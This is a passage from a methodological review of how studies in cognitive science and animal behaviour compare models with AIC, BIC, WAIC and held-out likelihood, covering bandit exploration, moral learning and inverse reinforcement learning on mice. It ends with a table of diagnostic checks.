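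The paper's formula for WAIC mistakenly adds the variance term, which the standard formula subtracts, so it would favor more complex models. In the mouse data, the bounded actor has nine parameters and the subjective actor eleven, because each participant has a separate perceptual uncertainty parameter for each of six target widths. If the variance term is close to the number of parameters, the wrong sign would give the subjective actor an undeserved advantage of about four units over the bounded actor and ten over the ideal observer.

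This is almost certainly a misprint and not a mistake in the analysis, because Straub and Rothkopf computed WAIC with ArviZ, a Python package that subtracts the variance. The exception in the finger data also suggests a misprint, since a smaller nested model would almost never win if the score rewarded extra parameters.

The scale of the WAIC values also needs checking. The paper converts them into Akaike weights with exp(−Δ/2), which is correct if WAIC is on the same minus-two scale as AIC. But the printed WAIC formula is on the log-likelihood scale, where the factor of one half does not belong. The subjective actor's reported weight of more than 0.98 implies a Δ of at least 7.8, which is a lead of at least 3.9 units of elpd on the minus-two scale. On the log-likelihood scale, the lead would be at least 7.8 units and the correct weight would be above 0.999, so confusing the scales could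 only have made the evidence look weaker. The standard errors that the paper plots for the WAIC differences are still a better guide than the weights.

The models also treat noise as independent from one video frame to the next, at 60 frames per second. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge that this probably inflates WAIC but see no reason for it to favor one model systematically. That is hard to be sure of, because someone who believes the target has a velocity will tend to overshoot it and then correct, which makes errors persist over time. The belief parameters could therefore partly capture correlated noise. WAIC always identified the true model in the paper's simulations, but those simulations used independent noise, so they don't test this possibility.

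The winning model, the subjective actor, still estimates perceptual uncertainty well above an independent measurement. The same participants had also judged target positions in a conventional experiment with two alternatives. In the five conditions with higher contrast, the subjective actor's estimates were on average 2.39 times as large as the conventional ones, compared with 3.46 times for the ideal observer.

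### Two more parameters for every person

Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, compared two rules for learning which of two slot machines pays more. One is the Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for updating an estimate and its uncertainty. The other imitates the basal ganglia, brain structures involved in choosing actions. Wang and colleagues combined each rule with four kinds of exploration and fitted the eight models separately to each participant's 200 choices.

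The basal ganglia rule was significantly better by AIC with every kind of exploration, but by BIC the two rules differed significantly only in the models where uncertainty had no effect on exploration.

The parameter counts explain most of this. With the best kind of exploration, the basal ganglia rule has four fitted parameters and the Kalman filter has two. The two extra parameters must raise a person's log-likelihood by 2 units to lower AIC, and by 5.3 to lower BIC. An average gain of about 5 units per person would produce the reported pattern. (The basal ganglia rule has five more constants, taken from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. They don't count as parameters here because the participants' choices did not influence them.)

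Before debating which penalty is right, one should ask whether each person needs their own extra parameters. The basal ganglia rule has two learning rates, one for a machine's average payout and one for how much the payout varies. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may differ too little in such a short task for individual rates to justify their BIC penalty. If so, everyone can share the same two rates. With 40 participants, for example, individual rates add 80 parameters, and BIC requires a total gain of 212 units, whereas shared rates add two parameters and require a gain of only 9. A hierarchical model, which draws each person's rates from a common distribution, lies between these extremes. One can test which version predicts best on held-out choices.

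In some of the other comparisons, AIC and BIC had to rank the models the same way. Wang and colleagues found that people explore both by giving uncertain options a bonus and by choosing more randomly when they are more uncertain overall. Under either learning rule, the model that combines both kinds of exploration has as many fitted parameters as the model with the bonus alone, so the penalties cancel. Agreement between the two criteria therefore adds no support for the combined model.

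### Money for oneself, pain for someone else

Leave-one-out can also fail to distinguish models that imply very different things about what people have learned. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023), 79 online participants repeatedly chose between two symbols. One usually brought them more money and gave another person a painful shock, while the other usually brought less money and gave a mild shock. (Participants watched recordings, so their choices caused no real shocks.) The reward has two features, money and the other person's pain, with weights w and 1 − w that vary between participants.

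Fornari and colleagues compared three learning models. The combined model learns a single overall value for each symbol. The early-weighting model learns separate values for money and pain but weights each outcome before learning from it. The late-weighting model learns separate, unweighted values and applies the weights only when choosing.

They fitted these models to the first ten choices in each of eight blocks per person, 6,320 choices in total. The leave-one-out scores of the three models were within one standard error of each other, which is unsurprising given how similar the models are. Early and late weighting predict the same choices because weighting the outcomes and then adding them gives the same total as adding them and then weighting the sums. The combined model differs only in having one learning rate instead of two. More choices of the same kind would therefore hardly have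 helped to tell the models apart.

The 632 choices that participants made right after a change in the task did separate the models. After the tenth choice, participants learned that either the money or the shocks would stop for the rest of the block. They then made an eleventh choice before seeing any new outcome.

To see why, take a participant with w = 0.9 who has learned the task perfectly. Outcomes count as +1 or −1, and each symbol gives its usual outcome 80% of the time. The symbols therefore differ by 1.2 in expected money and by 1.2 in the opposite direction in expected pain. If the softmax multiplies values by 2, the probabilities of choosing the kinder symbol are:

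| Model | Money and shocks | Shocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 13% | 13% |
| Early weighting | 13% | 56% |
| Late weighting | 13% | 92% |

Real participants who had favored money chose the kinder symbol slightly more than half the time once the money stopped. Early weighting predicted this well. The combined model predicted no change, and late weighting predicted far too large a change.

However, the 92% also assumes that people drop their weights when only one kind of outcome remains. As Fornari and colleagues point out, a late-weighting model that keeps the weights would make almost the same predictions as early weighting, and in the example it would also predict 56%. The eleventh choice is therefore much stronger evidence against the combined model than against late weighting. The case for early weighting also rests on participants' reports of how often each symbol led to each outcome.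 They distinguished the symbols more sharply on the outcome they cared about more, as they should if their preferences had affected their learning.

The paper supports the ranking with the spread of each model's log-likelihood over 4,000 posterior draws. The spread for early weighting does not overlap with the others, but that spread reflects only uncertainty about the parameters. A standard error based on the 79 per-person differences between models would also reflect uncertainty from the choice of participants. It is reassuring that early weighting predicted best for most individuals.

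A second group of 27 people did the learning task in person and also had the chance to give up money to reduce someone's pain. Those with a higher estimated w gave up less money (a rank correlation of −0.47). This is evidence that w describes something people carry from one situation to another, and no score computed from the original choices could have provided it.

### How many goals does a mouse have?

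Two IRL studies used the same recordings of two groups of ten mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. One group was thirsty and could find water at the end of one passage.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model the reward at time t as a weighted sum of maps:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖₜ uₖ(s)

The map uₖ gives a reward for every location s, and its weight αₖₜ drifts gradually over time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a mouse pursues one intention at a time and switches abruptly between intentions, each with its own reward.

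Both studies used 200 trajectories from thirsty mice and 207 from non-thirsty mice, and held out 20% of each set. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found that the held-out log-likelihood began to level off at two maps, one with reward at the water and one with reward at the exit. A third map repeated the water map. Two maps were also best for the non-thirsty mice.

Zhu and colleagues found that, for the thirsty mice, the held-out log-likelihood rose as they increased the number of intentions from one to four, but BIC was lowest at two. They chose two intentions based on BIC and called them "thirsty" and "tired".

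BIC heavily penalizes adding a third intention. Each intention can have a different reward for every location and each of four actions, or 508 numbers. Ashwood and colleagues put the size of such a dataset at about 4,000 decisions. If BIC counts all 508 numbers and treats every decision as an observation, another intention must raise the log-likelihood by roughly 2,100 units. Guessing evenly among the four actions gives a log-likelihood of about −5,500, so the required gain is 38% of the largest possible improvement over guessing. But the data cannot determine all 508 numbers, especially if the mice visited some locations very rarely. The better BIC score for two intentions is therefore weak evidence that there are only two.

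The held-out score is probably biased in the opposite direction. The fitting algorithm can stop at different solutions, so Zhu and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the solution with the highest log-likelihood on the test trajectories. A model with more intentions has more places to stop, so it is likely to gain more from this selection. Choosing the starting point by its fit to the training trajectories, then scoring the test trajectories once, would fix this without extra computation. Ashwood and colleagues used held-out trajectories to choose several settings, including how quickly the weights could drift, so their held-out scores are somewhat optimistic too.

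Even with unbiased scores, the two studies might not agree on the number of maps or intentions. Two maps with drifting weights can produce a range of rewards, while two intentions produce only two. Extra intentions may therefore approximate a gradual change in reward. They may also capture differences between mice, since each group pooled ten animals. Leaving out whole mice would test whether they capture these differences.

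Another possibility is that extra intentions act as a memory. The model infers the current intention from what the mouse has done so far, so earlier actions can affect its predictions even if the rewards depend only on location. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, include memory explicitly by letting the reward depend on the last few locations. They also let the chance of switching intentions depend on where the animal is. The model of Zhu and colleagues is a special case of theirs. On two animal datasets, Ke and colleagues report better results with these additions than without them. Memory adds parameters, though. The maze is a branching tree, so remembering one previous location increases the number of states from 127 to 379. A researcher who finds three or four intentions should check whether two are enough once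 the model has some memory.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between a left and a right water spout. Only one spout gave water, and the spouts were swapped whenever a mouse had learned which one it was. BIC was similar for two and three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because it made more biological sense. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the BIC scores are not evidence for three intentions over two.

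In the same experiment, the model described each situation by the mouse's last few choices and their outcomes. The held-out log-likelihood peaked with a history of three trials, which gives 64 possible situations. With longer histories, even the training log-likelihood fell. Since the models are nested, the algorithm must have missed the maximum. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to having too little data for so many situations. Whatever the reason, AIC or BIC computed from such a fit would be wrong.

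### Agreement between AIC and BIC, with a discrepancy elsewhere

In Farashahi and Soltani (2021), *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies*, AIC and BIC selected the same model from 24 candidates. The study analyzed data from 67 people who learned the reward probabilities of 27 objects with different shapes, patterns and colors. One feature, such as shape, was informative by itself, and the other two were informative only in combination. In the selected model, people learn about the informative feature and the combination of the other two.

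Toward the end of the session, two of the losing models differed slightly in how well they fitted people's choices. The model that learns about each object separately did better than the one that learns only about features. But when participants estimated the reward probabilities directly, the object model did not explain their estimates better.

Farashahi and Soltani trace this to similarity between the candidates. The object values correlated at 0.86 with the winning model's predictions. As people learned about combinations, the object model's fit improved, even if nobody was learning about individual objects. To check this, they regressed participants' estimates on the feature, combination and object values together. The object values explained a median of only 0.9% more of the variance, which was not significant.

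Reward features can mislead in the same way. If drivers avoid hills and traffic signals, and steep streets in their city tend to be narrow, a feature set with street width can beat one with signals alone. That result would not show that drivers care about width, and fitting the union of the two sets should make that clear.

### What to check next

The table lists the disagreements in these studies, along with the one between WAIC and PSIS-LOO, and suggests a next step for each.

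| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| AIC favors the larger model and BIC does not, as in Wang and colleagues | The gain per parameter lies between 1 and ½ log n | Try sharing the extra parameters across people, then compare held-out predictions |
| BIC and error in route shares favor different models, as in Danielsson and colleagues | The measures penalize different mistakes | Plot predicted against observed shares, and leave out whole pairs of zones |
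| Trajectory error improves but likelihood gets worse | The model predicts an average of distinct paths | Compare the log probability of held-out trajectories |
| WAIC favors a simpler model for one person, but a test in new conditions favors the larger one, as in Straub and Rothkopf | The scores measure different prediction tasks | Leave out the unit that matches the intended use, and look at differences for each trial |
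| WAIC and PSIS-LOO differ noticeably | A few observations strongly affect the posterior | Inspect the observations with high k-hat values |
| Leave-one-out scores are tied, but a changed task separates the models, as in Fornari and colleagues | The models make nearly the same predictions in the original task | Collect choices where the predictions differ, and vary any assumptions added for the new task |
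| Held-out likelihood favors more intentions than BIC, as in Zhu and colleagues | BIC counts parameters the data cannot determine, or the test set influenced the fit | Choose starting points on training data, leave out whole animals, and add memory |
| Training likelihood falls when the model grows | The algorithm did not find the maximum | Improve the fit before computing AIC or BIC |
| Choices and stated beliefs rank the losing models differently, as in Farashahi and Soltani | One candidate resembles the best model | Fit the competing explanations together |
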